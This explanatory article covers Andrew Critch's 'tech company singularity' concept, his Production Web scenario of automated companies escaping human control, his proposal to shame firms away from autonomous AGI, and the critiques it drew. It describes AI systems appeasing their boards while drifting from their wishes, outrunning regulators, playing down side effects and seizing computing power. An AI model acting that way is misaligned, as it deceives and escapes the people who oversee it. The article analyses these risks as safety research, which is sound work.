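# Andrew Critch's "tech company singularity" and his proposal for steering it to reduce existential risk

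## Critch's earlier concern: automated companies competing without human control, 2020–2021

A tech company singularity is the point at which a technology company can become a world leader in essentially any industry within about a year of choosing to. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the idea in May 2022, along with a proposal for steering such companies so that AI is less likely to end in human extinction. The proposal grew out of a worry he had developed over the previous two years about companies that no longer need people to run them. A company could reach the singularity with its human directors firmly in charge, unlike the companies in Critch's earlier stories, which have handed their decisions to software.

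Critch wrote his doctoral thesis at Berkeley on applications of algebraic geometry to machine learning. He has worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street, cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality, and held a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI might go wrong. When he began writing about automated companies, he was a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

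### From one AI system to many

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or an equally grave and permanent loss. Much writing on AI and x-risk starts from a scenario in which a single system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cognitive capabilities that fully generalize those of humans, escapes its makers' control and takes over. The main remedy in that scenario is alignment, which means getting an AI system to do, or at least try to do, what some person or institution wants. Forecasters call a future with one dominant power "unipolar" and a future with several "multipolar". Critch worried more about a multipolar future in which many companies, states and AI systems each act more or less as their owners asked but together cause something that none of the owners wanted.

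In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) described the use of AI as delegation and classified it by the number of parties involved. In "single/single" delegation, one person or well-organised institution delegates to one AI system; in "multi/multi" delegation, many people delegate to many systems. Most technical work on catastrophic risk dealt with single/single delegation, but they doubted that the world would stay that simple for long. They reasoned that once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival laboratories will want to build their own.

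The same work contains an early version of the later stories. Idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient, and other such corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy without people, people would have no bargaining power left. Critch and Krueger then present what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People can live only within narrow limits of air, water, temperature and food, and machines tolerate far more, so a large and unstoppable change to the Earth would probably kill us unless someone made sure it didn't. In an economy of autonomous corporations, no one in particular would be responsible for that.

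In November of that year, Critch (2020) argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that progress on single/single alignment would therefore not be enough, and that researchers needed to take this into account. He compared his unease to what he had felt in 2011, when he came to believe that deep learning would take off and that hardly anyone was preparing to make it safe. Now he expected alignment to take off, and feared that hardly anyone was preparing for a society full of individually well-behaved machines.

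### The Production Web

The 2020 post gave no concrete account of how such a society might kill people. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), published that March, gave several, most of them versions of a story Critch called the Production Web.

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software firms use it to build management assistants, which analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels. Companies that automate their management close deals faster and gain an advantage over those that don't, so the practice spreads through nearly every industry. In some firms, the software replaces the CEO.

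Critch later explained, in the discussion under the post, what the boards of directors are doing in the meantime. At first, the automated CEO meets its board regularly and the board corrects its course. But these meetings take time and rivals are moving faster, so the board tells the CEO to act more and more without consulting it, even if the CEO warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Each board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement that would let them all stop. Critch cites antitrust law as one of the obstacles.

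The most automated companies, in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a web that can operate with no input from other companies. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired their human workers on very generous packages and replaced them with machines. Goods become extremely cheap. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts offer little help because antitrust law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are doing very well.

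Eventually everyone is certain that the companies are pursuing aims incompatible with human survival. By then their plants are too well defended to shut down, and too many people depend on them. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and production gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch then described variants that differ in detail but end the same way. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their own rules or fall behind. A fast variant has automated trading organisations instead of ordinary companies, and factories are spreading over the Earth little more than a year after a software release.

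This sameness is what he meant by a "robust agent-agnostic process", a course of events that tends to reach the same outcome whoever carries out each step, and that recovers when disturbed. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray hurries to rejoin them. The people in front may drop to the back, but the group still arrives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, commented that in markets, roles such as producer and consumer, and facts such as whether monopolies or unions exist, explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do. In the Production Web, the driving process is competitive pressure to produce, which Critch likens to a control loop, such as a thermostat holding a room at one temperature.

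If Critch is right, aligning or closing one company would not help much, because another would take its place. He wanted both AI systems with strong preferences against pushing people aside and less competitive pressure. He conceded that nobody had yet worked out how much pressure would be tolerable.

The variants show that the story ends the same way even when the order of events changes. They are weaker evidence about the conditions Critch didn't change. In every version, the economy adopts the most efficient method almost as soon as one exists, and every government fails to act in time. One reader who greatly admired the post objected that large firms can stay inefficient for years and that customers sometimes revolt.

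### The exchange with Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked why each company in the story would more or less maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate and trade with the web, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished, which would include keeping them alive. If the machines can keep their factories supplied with electricity, aligned machines would put the same effort into keeping people supplied with food and oxygen. He also didn't see why an aligned CEO would not explain to the board where things were heading.

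Critch answered that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He himself thought of it as a matter of degree, and considered it very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1. Multiply 1 by itself a million times and the result is still 1. Do the same with 0.9999 and almost nothing is left. The natural logarithm of 0.9999 is about −0.0001, and a million times that is −100, so

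0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−100) ≈ 4 × 10^(−44).

The arithmetic is correct, but applying it to companies requires three assumptions. The degree of alignment has to behave like a probability, the chance that a given decision does no fatal harm. That chance has to stay at 0.9999 at every step, given that all the earlier steps went well. And a single failure has to be enough to ruin everything, with no opportunity to notice and repair it. Changing any of these assumptions changes the result enormously. For example, if the failures all stem from one flaw that a system either has or does not have, a million decisions may be hardly riskier than one. Critch himself acknowledged that systems that are aligned well enough might correct themselves towards full alignment, a possibility he called a "basin of convergence", though he doubted that the basin was wide. The calculation works as a warning about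 rounding, but he did not offer it as a forecast.

Critch had used a similar calculation in the 2020 post, where the assumptions are easier to see. Suppose people carry out some AI operation a million times, and any one of those operations could cause a catastrophe. He calculated that to be even 55 percent sure of avoiding one, people must be 99.99994 percent sure, on average, that each operation won't cause it.

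In the second half of his answer, Critch described a company's single-minded pursuit of profit as a tragedy of the commons, in which each board does what makes sense given what the others are doing and all of them end up worse off. He admitted that he should have written "bargaining failure" more often in the story. Companies can agree more easily on simple aims, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values, so they gradually give up the complicated aims, with each board consenting to its share of the loss.

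Christiano did not accept the description. He considered an AI that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting ever further from what the board really wants a clear case of misalignment, which alignment research was meant to prevent. Their disagreement was therefore partly about terminology. They also disagreed about how large an advantage a company or country gains by neglecting human values. Christiano thought it tiny. He estimated that if people on average save 99 percent of their income and he saves only 95, his share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case.) Critch agreed that supporting humanity takes few resources in the long run, but he expected the early years to determine the outcome. He imagined two cultures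 that both mean to preserve human values. Inside one of them, a faction devoted to efficiency grows too slowly to alarm the leaders of either culture. Eventually its automated companies give that culture a threatening lead, and the other culture lets a similar faction grow in order to keep up.

Christiano questioned why that faction would beat people who care about human flourishing and also invest for the future. Suppose the United States and China each have an industry making the same product. For the Production Web to overwhelm both countries, the two industries must cooperate better than the two governments do, yet an American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would lose money. Critch came closest to a concrete reply when he suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less where both gained. That is an ordinary bargain, and his suggestion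 does not explain why machines could make such bargains when their owners could not. This is the weakest part of the story, and Critch and Christiano did not reach agreement on it.

### Critch's odds, and the research he thought neglected

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, doubted that governments would allow this. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China made up about two fifths of the world economy and a still larger share of the AI and computing industries. He argued that governments regulate companies and invade small countries over threats far smaller than extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Critch asked Shulman to put a percentage on this and offered his own. He gave at least a 10 percent chance to a scenario in which two or more cultures each progressively give up control over their technology, and over the safety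 of what it does, until humanity dies out against its will. He gave about 3 percent at most to a takeover of the world by a single actor. He presented these figures as odds at which he would bet and showed no calculation behind them, so they indicate little more than how he ranked the dangers. He added that both had fallen considerably in about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the harms of their work and governments were pushing to regulate the industry.

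The ranking fits the advice Critch had been giving researchers. In the 2020 post, he scored fields out of ten for how helpful they were to existential safety and how neglected they were, and called the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, a core part of alignment research that aims to teach machines what people want, scored 1 on both. Computational social choice, which designs algorithms for group decisions, scored 7 for helpfulness and 5 for neglect. Work on holding people and institutions accountable for what their AI systems do scored 8 and 7. Critch scored preference learning low partly because he believed that companies release a product as soon as it is reliable enough, so better alignment would mostly bring the release date forward and leave less time for treaties.

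Christiano saw a contradiction between this and the Production Web, where companies knowingly accept less well-aligned systems in exchange for speed. Critch replied that companies apply the wrong threshold. They check whether a system is reliable enough to maintain or improve their own competitive position, but nobody checks whether the world can survive many such systems competing at once. Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher in the discussion, also objected that people with well-aligned AI could have it work out how to cooperate. Critch had called a version of that plan a terrible idea in 2020, arguing that people who leave such questions to machines lose the ability to check the answers.

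Critch's advice was for newcomers, and he was not asking Christiano or anyone else to abandon alignment. He thought an additional capable person would do more good studying how AI-equipped companies and countries might bargain with and govern one another than working on alignment. Trillion-dollar companies would pay to make their systems do what they wanted, whereas almost nobody worried about existential risk was working on this. He expected the neglect to last at least another three to five years.

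## The 2022 definition of a tech company singularity, its forecast date and the objections

In the Production Web, boards gradually lose control of their companies. In a short post in May 2022, Critch turned to companies whose boards still have control. He published it on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites whose members often write about AI risk. He wrote that he had found the concept of a tech company singularity useful for forecasting, and he offered it as an alternative to asking when a machine will match a human.

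### The definition

Critch defines a fully general tech company as a technology company able to become a world leader in essentially any industry within about a year, if its board and chief executive agree to. A tech company singularity is a technology company's transition into a fully general one.

The definition depends on what a company is able to do. A company that could lead the world in shipbuilding but stays out, perhaps to avoid heavy regulation or a risk to public health, is still fully general. This makes a tech company singularity hard to observe, because outsiders may never learn what the company could have done unless it tries, and even then they learn about a year late.

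Critch's wording requires leadership in whichever industry the company picks, but doesn't seem to require leading several at once. He also specifies *a* world leader, so second or third place would presumably be enough. The word "essentially" allows exceptions, but he doesn't say how many industries a company may fail in or how large those industries may be.

When a reader asked what counts as a year of effort, Critch answered that a company has chosen to make the effort once its board and chief executive agree. If the employees then refuse to go along, the company has tried and failed. A company's ability therefore depends partly on its employees' willingness, and a company that needs fewer workers has fewer people who can refuse. The same reader asked what makes a company a "tech company". Critch thought this made no difference, since only companies already called tech companies had a reasonable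 chance of meeting the other conditions.

The time limit separates a fully general company from an ordinary conglomerate. Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009, and Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. At that pace, a rich company can enter only a handful of industries in a generation.

Critch compares the tech company singularity with AGI and autonomous AGI, or AAGI. An AAGI is an artificial agent that can do essentially anything a human can, at least as fast, following a directive it has chosen itself. Like his definition for companies, his definition of AAGI includes an ability, a choice and a time limit, but the machine makes the choice. He also measures the agent against a human, whereas he measures the company against other companies. He uses "AI singularity" to mean the change from having only narrow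 AI, which handles particular kinds of task, to having AGI.

A tech company singularity and an AI singularity could come in either order. A company has employees, buildings and bank accounts as well as software, and its employees can do the work its software can't, so it might become fully general with AI that falls well short of AGI. Conversely, a company could have AGI running on its servers but not yet be fully general, because it owns no mines, shipyards or banking licences.

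Readers on the EA Forum found the line between AGI and AAGI harder to draw. One asked whether Critch meant that an AGI would be safe while its makers kept it boxed in, and unsafe once they set it to pursue the same objectives autonomously. Another suggested that keeping an AGI from becoming an AAGI by accident would require "inner alignment", meaning that the goals a system learns in training are the ones its trainers intended. Critch answered neither, though the distinction matters to his proposal because he wanted companies to build AGI without building AAGI. Going by his wording, an agent that works alone for days on a customer's order is not an AAGI, since the directive came from the customer. It is unclear from his definition whether an agent that adds its own aims along the way would be one.

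### Before or after AGI

Critch lists four ways the event might combine with AGI, and in three of them the company becomes fully general first. It could then help to prevent AAGI, for instance by supporting regulation and making it feasible. It could enable AGI but not AAGI, if technology companies keep to useful, controllable products. His examples of such products were Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Or it could enable AAGI, if companies allow experiments that train agents to fight and outthink one another to survive.

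In the fourth case, a company first develops AGI that is safe and not autonomous, then uses it to become fully general. Critch thought it almost certain that AAGI would not bring a company to this point, because a system that is hard to control doesn't help the company do things and might destroy the company. Unsafe AGI could also prevent a tech company singularity by destroying the company or the world.

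Critch thought that if a tech company singularity came first, humanity's best chance of survival would be to prevent AAGI and reach AGI without it. He saw "some chance" that the singularity would come first but gave no number. The post contains little argument for why such a powerful company would support AI regulation when it could as easily lobby against it. Critch's answer was that outsiders would have to press for the right outcome, which is the purpose of his steering proposal. The definition gives them a target, since a company has a known board, investors and regulators.

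### Whether the target moves

A LessWrong reader pointed out that new industries appear and the best firms in old ones improve. The reader asked whether, if several companies became fully general, each would have to be able to copy whatever the others could do.

Critch said no. He meant the standard to be "non-recursive" and to rest on what industry could do in 2022. He found that year a bit arbitrary, but doubted that choosing 2010 instead would have made much difference. He offered to add this to the post if enough readers voted for the question, and the post's definition still doesn't mention it.

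His answer prevents an endless race between fully general companies, but it strains the ordinary meaning of leadership, which is relative to the competition. In 2030 a company might be able to build ships as well as the best shipyard of 2022 did and still trail the best shipyard of 2030. It would seem to meet the definition as Critch clarified it, although nobody in shipbuilding would call it a world leader.

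### Buying coal companies

The reader who asked about effort wanted to know whether it would count if Alphabet, Google's parent company, put 99 percent of its resources into buying coal companies and so became a world leader in coal. The reader also asked whether it would count if Alphabet instead hired away all their employees and bought the equipment and infrastructure. Critch explained when a company has made a choice, but did not settle whether purchases count.

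Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. That year, the stock market valued Peabody, the largest American coal producer, at a few billion dollars, and Coal India, which mines roughly three quarters of India's coal, at a little under $30 billion. China Shenhua, the most valuable listed coal producer, was worth around $100 billion. On price alone, Alphabet could have bought both Peabody and Coal India at a generous premium with one year's capital budget, or all three companies with two years'.

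State ownership is an obstacle as well as price. The Indian government owns most of Coal India, and a Chinese state company owns most of China Shenhua. Neither country is likely to sell its main coal producer to an American technology company. Alphabet could probably buy Peabody, but Coal India mines several times as much coal as Peabody. Even in this cheap industry, Alphabet could buy the lead more easily in the United States than worldwide.

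In other industries, the purchase is harder. Saudi Aramco, the largest oil company, is worth well over a trillion dollars, and the Saudi state owns nearly all of it. American law largely keeps companies with non-financial businesses from owning an ordinary bank, so Alphabet would have to give up most of what it does to buy one. A review by competition authorities can also take up the whole year. Microsoft, already a large firm in the video game industry, announced in January 2022 that it would buy the publisher Activision Blizzard for about $69 billion, and completed the deal 21 months later.

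If purchases count, then, the definition partly measures wealth, and a rich company could pass in some small industries without any advance in AI. If they don't count, some industries may be impossible for any company to lead within a year. A new mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, with most of that time spent on exploration, permits, financing and construction. A company could therefore lead the world in mining within a year only by taking over existing mines. Critch could exclude mining under the word "essentially", but he would then need to say what else he excludes.

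### Selling to miners instead

Another LessWrong reader broadly agreed with the post but doubted that leading an industry was the right test. The reader imagined two general technology companies, one that goes into mining and another that sells research, coordination and other mental work to existing miners. The reader expected the second company and its customers to be more competitive, especially over a single year, because mining depends on slow institutions. For example, a good miner must be skilled at negotiating permits with a government, which is not a typical software problem. The reader therefore expected general technology companies to take a growing share of the economy by absorbing other industries' profits, but seldom to become leading miners themselves.

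Critch does not reply in the discussion, but his definition partly answers the objection because it fixes the standard at 2022 levels. A company entering mining would have to match the miners of 2022, who had no such help, rather than beat rivals equipped with a competitor's AI. The 2022 standard does not address the permits, however. The objection also reveals a risk in using the definition as a warning sign. AI suppliers could come to hold the decisive skills in every industry and collect most of the profit, even though no single company could take over a mine or a shipyard within a year. Power over the economy would then have shifted in much the way that worried Critch, without meeting his definition of a tech company singularity.

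### The two forecasts

Before he wrote the post, Critch had made two forecasts of when a tech company singularity would occur. On 21 July 2021, he predicted it would happen between 2030 and 2035. On 11 April 2022, he revised this to between 2027 and 2033, which moved the midpoint two and a half years earlier. Google had announced PaLM and OpenAI had announced a new version of DALL-E in the week before the revision, but Critch does not say in the post why he changed his forecast.

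It also doesn't give a probability for either range, so a reader can't tell whether Critch thought the later one was 60 or 95 percent likely. This limits how wrong he could be. The window opens in January 2027, so nothing that had happened by December 2026 could refute the forecast, but the evidence does affect how plausible the window's early years are.

### AI's abilities by the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that METR's estimate for a new model had reached about 12 hours by March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated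 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original graph showed horizons doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models were still improving rapidly in November and becoming harder to measure.

A full-time job takes up around 2,000 hours a year. If horizons kept doubling every four months from 12 hours, models would reach tasks of that length after

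log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings, and 7.4 × 4 months ≈ 30 months,

which, counted from early 2026, is the summer of 2028, near the start of Critch's window. At the slower pace that Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, the same calculation gives late 2029 at the earliest.

Such extrapolations have large errors. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year, but by March she called that forecast much too conservative. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Its November update added tasks that take people far longer.

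The larger difficulty is that a person-year of software work is a small and unusual part of running an industry. Coal India alone employs more than 200,000 people. A company can run many copies of a model at once, but only some of the work can be split into pieces that a computer can check. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did worse. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the new AI tests that the models designed useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where success can be confirmed quickly. It is poorly suited to deciding whether to open a mine, because the result may not be known for ten years.

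AI is also speeding up AI research. A METR study of Anthropic, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration could bring Critch's date forward, because better models would arrive sooner. It is not evidence of generality, because Anthropic already leads the AI research industry.

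Results on paid work are less impressive. In June 2026, Dunham (2026) reported in *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* that AI agents rarely met professional standards on a new benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Newer models have come out since then, so this result only covers agents available by mid-2026. Businesses are also still hiring people for work that involves AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, and shifts in which services clients wanted. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and demand for freelancers is only indirect evidence of what its models can do alone.

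### AI in charge of a business

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI models in charge of simulated and real small businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money left in the bank. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 over five runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about $11,200. So models can keep a business going for the year that Critch's definition allows, at least in a simulation.

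AI agents have done worse at running real shops. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent built on Google's Gemini a budget of $21,000 and a café in Stockholm, with human baristas to do the physical work. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that by mid-May the agent had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. It had arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, which is a very small example of the negotiation that the LessWrong reader thought ordinary software couldn't do. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon's staff blamed the model's limited working memory, which made it lose track of old orders.

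Andon's shop in San Francisco had a similar problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) recounted that the shop's AI manager fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed readers to a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

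In the most recent trial, on 30 November 2026, the strongest public models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each devised and started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the models could not approach strangers to make a sale, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. The results page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a seller of same-day funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503.

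Few human founders turn a profit in their first three days either, so the losses mean little. The trial does show that the models could open accounts, build websites and take payments without help, so finding something people want to buy looks like the harder part. A technology company would also have experienced managers working with its models, and Critch's definition lets it use them. These trials are therefore better evidence about AI working alone than about companies like Alphabet or OpenAI.

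The companies' actions so far fit the LessWrong reader's expectation fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from subscriptions and access to their models, which firms in other industries use. Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to discover drugs with AI, and in January 2024 Isomorphic agreed to look for drug candidates for the established drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis. Waymo is the clearest case of a technology company entering an old industry under its own name, and it took eleven years to open to the public in one metropolitan area. This doesn't prove that the companies are unable to compete with firms in other industries, since selling to those firms may be more profitable.

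The earliest date in Critch's range would be right only if some company became able during 2027 to choose an unfamiliar industry and be among its leaders a year later. No public evidence from 2026 shows that any company is that close. By 2033 the software could be very different, and the outcome may then depend on how quickly a company can get permits and build plants, and on whether plants it buys count towards meeting the definition.

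## The 2022 proposal to steer companies away from autonomous AI, and the replies

Critch argued that if a company may soon be able to lead almost any industry, outsiders should try to influence the kind of AI it builds on the way there. In *Tech company singularities, and steering them to reduce x-risk*, the 2022 post that introduced the concept, he suggested a way to keep companies to AI that people can use and control, which was to shame those that build "useless/flashy" systems, such as agents that learn to fight for survival in environments resembling evolution.

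### The argument

Critch did not number his steps, and he left some of them unstated. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A technology company has identifiable decision-makers, namely its board and chief executive.
2. These people depend on others. They need scientists to work for them, investors to fund them, regulators to permit what they do, and a public that thinks well enough of them.
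3. An autonomous AGI (AAGI), which sets its own directives, is dangerous to everyone and of little use to the company that makes it.
4. Useful, controllable AI can give the company nearly everything it wants.
5. So if scientists, investors, regulators and the public treat building AAGI as shameful, the company has good reason to give it up and loses little by doing so.

Few would dispute that boards depend on staff and money, but the argument depends on the claim that AAGI is of little use. If that is true, a company should need no shaming to avoid building it. Critch's answer is that AAGI is "flashy". A machine that fights to stay alive is impressive and can win its makers attention. Shame works well against that motive because it makes the attention unwelcome, but it would do much less to stop a company that expected to earn a trillion dollars from AAGI.

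### What Critch would tell each audience

Critch would tell scientists that a system built to fight for its own survival is less useful than one built to help people. He would also appeal to two dangers they already recognise. He described a detonated nuclear weapon as the uncontrolled version of a reactor, and a germ leaked from a laboratory as the uncontrolled version of "gain-of-function" research. Some gain-of-function experiments make a germ more infectious or deadly in order to study it.

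The laboratory comparison fits his purpose better than the nuclear one. A leak turns useful research into a disaster by accident, and a company might lose control of an AI system in the same way. Engineers build nuclear bombs deliberately and separately from reactors, usually with much more highly enriched material, and governments want them because they are so destructive. Nine countries have them despite the stigma. If AAGI turned out to be like the bomb, some governments would find it both dangerous and useful, a combination that Critch's argument leaves out.

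Critch thought the public needed the least persuading, since many people already fear AI because they can't control it. He asked researchers not to mock this fear, which he considered correct.

Regulators would hear that uncontrollable autonomous systems are good for little except terrorism, that giving machines survival instincts for show is frightening and destabilising, and that many scientists already agree. Investors would hear that such systems are useless as well as harmful, that the scientists their companies hope to hire are turning against this work, and that regulators will be suspicious of any company that uses its computing power for it.

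The cases for regulators and investors therefore depend on scientists being persuaded first. Critch wrote that many were being persuaded, and that he had found his points fairly easy to make since about 2016, but he offered no survey or count. He expected the rapid advances from 2022 onward to help, and recommended repeating the arguments from time to time because people who had not cared about existential risk before might start to.

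All of this relies on persuasion. Critch hoped that companies would support regulation, but his post contains no draft law, no test of whether a system is controllable and no penalty for building one that isn't. The history of gain-of-function research shows how much such details matter. In 2014, after several laboratory accidents and a campaign by worried scientists, the US government paused new funding for some of these experiments. Three years later it replaced the pause with a review procedure, and what researchers could do with federal money then depended on how officials applied that procedure.

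### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Critch wanted companies to develop "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, instead of AAGI. The term comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. He argued that people value AI for what it does, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and each of these tasks has an end. Many task-specific systems could together do everything a general intelligence could, provided that one of their services is developing new ones. He therefore treats "comprehensive" in CAIS as equivalent to "general" in AGI.

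AI would still speed up AI development, but much as an industry improves its products. Some systems would help engineers build others, but a finished translation system would not contain machinery for redesigning itself. CAIS also allows agents, as long as their jobs are limited and they don't rewrite themselves.

Drexler applied this to medical research. To see the difference, suppose a company wants a drug to treat a lung disease. With separate services, one system reads the literature and proposes proteins the drug might act on, and the company's scientists pick one. Another system suggests molecules that might bind to that protein. Others predict which molecules would be toxic and work out how to make the rest, while a system from a different supplier looks for flaws in the plan. Staff run the laboratory tests, and a regulator and an ethics committee decide whether to allow trials in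 people. None of the systems has the goal of getting the drug approved. If the toxicity predictions prove poor, the company can test that system separately and replace it.

Now suppose the company gives the whole project to one agent and tells it to get an effective drug approved as soon as possible. The agent chooses the protein, orders compounds, hires laboratories, recruits hospitals and changes the plan as results come in. This could be faster, because nobody has to pass work from one system to the next. But the agent could also advance its goal by playing down a side effect or by acquiring far more computing power than anyone expected. It also could not reach the goal if someone switched it off. Drexler quotes the alignment researcher Nate Soares, who warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that nobody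 needs to hand over so broad a task, because managers, doctors and regulators already divide it among themselves, and AI could help them oversee each part.

Even this agent is working on the company's directive, whereas an AAGI might stop working on the lung disease altogether. Critch could therefore call AAGI useless with some confidence, but that is much harder to say of an agent that carries out the company's request without supervision.

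It has since become normal for one large language model to do many jobs, which seems to fit poorly with Drexler's picture of separate services. He kept that picture in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, where he described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

### Whether agents would win anyway

The independent writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the market would favour "agent AIs", which act themselves, over "tool AIs", which give people information to act on.

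Branwen argues on economic grounds that a person who must approve each step slows down a fast machine. Suppose a trade takes one second of computing and one second of human checking. Software that runs 100 times faster cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.01, making the trade slightly less than twice as fast. Removing the person as well cuts it to 0.01 seconds, about 100 times faster again. The better the software becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person. Branwen's examples include high-frequency trading, military drones and chess teams that pair a person with a computer, where the person's mistakes increasingly decided who lost.

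Branwen also argued that agents learn better than tools. A tool might study a fixed list of chemicals to predict which new ones would make good drugs, while an agent could choose which compound to test next and concentrate on those it is least sure about. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to play at a professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen added a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools, because an agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions. As Branwen acknowledged, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. The proof also doesn't account for any harm the agent does to other people while learning.

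Drexler replied that the argument about speed applies only to some decisions. He accepted that competition would push people to let AI control trades and missile defences. In strategic decisions, he argued, quality matters more than speed, and a system able to make an excellent decision could just as well offer a person several excellent options. Drug development supports his view. Trials take years because diseases and side effects take time to appear. If people spend six months of a ten-year project deliberating, removing them saves only 5 percent of the time.

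Much of what Branwen calls agency can also fit inside a service. Deciding which compound to test next is a limited task, and so are many of the other "actions" in the essay, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or which examples to learn from. These actions make a system more capable without giving it aims in the wider world.

Drexler conceded, however, that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good services would make the agents easier to build. He thought somebody would likely build them out of curiosity and long-standing ambition unless others actively prevented it. He considered people who set an agent to make as much money as possible a particularly difficult problem. Critch's campaign might deter the curious, but it is less likely to deter people who want money, because such an agent would be useful to them.

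*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives customer demand as a reason why AI companies are making their systems more like agents, as Branwen had predicted. This demand makes Critch's task harder, because companies would have to stop while going further was still profitable, at a point that neither he nor Drexler could specify. It doesn't refute Critch, since customers want agents that carry out the customers' own wishes.

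### AAGI by accident

Critch left unanswered a question on the EA Forum about whether AGI might turn into AAGI by accident. This possibility is a serious problem for the proposal. Shame influences what people decide to build, but a company could set out to make only useful products, with the full approval of its scientists and investors, and still end up with a system pursuing an aim that nobody gave it.

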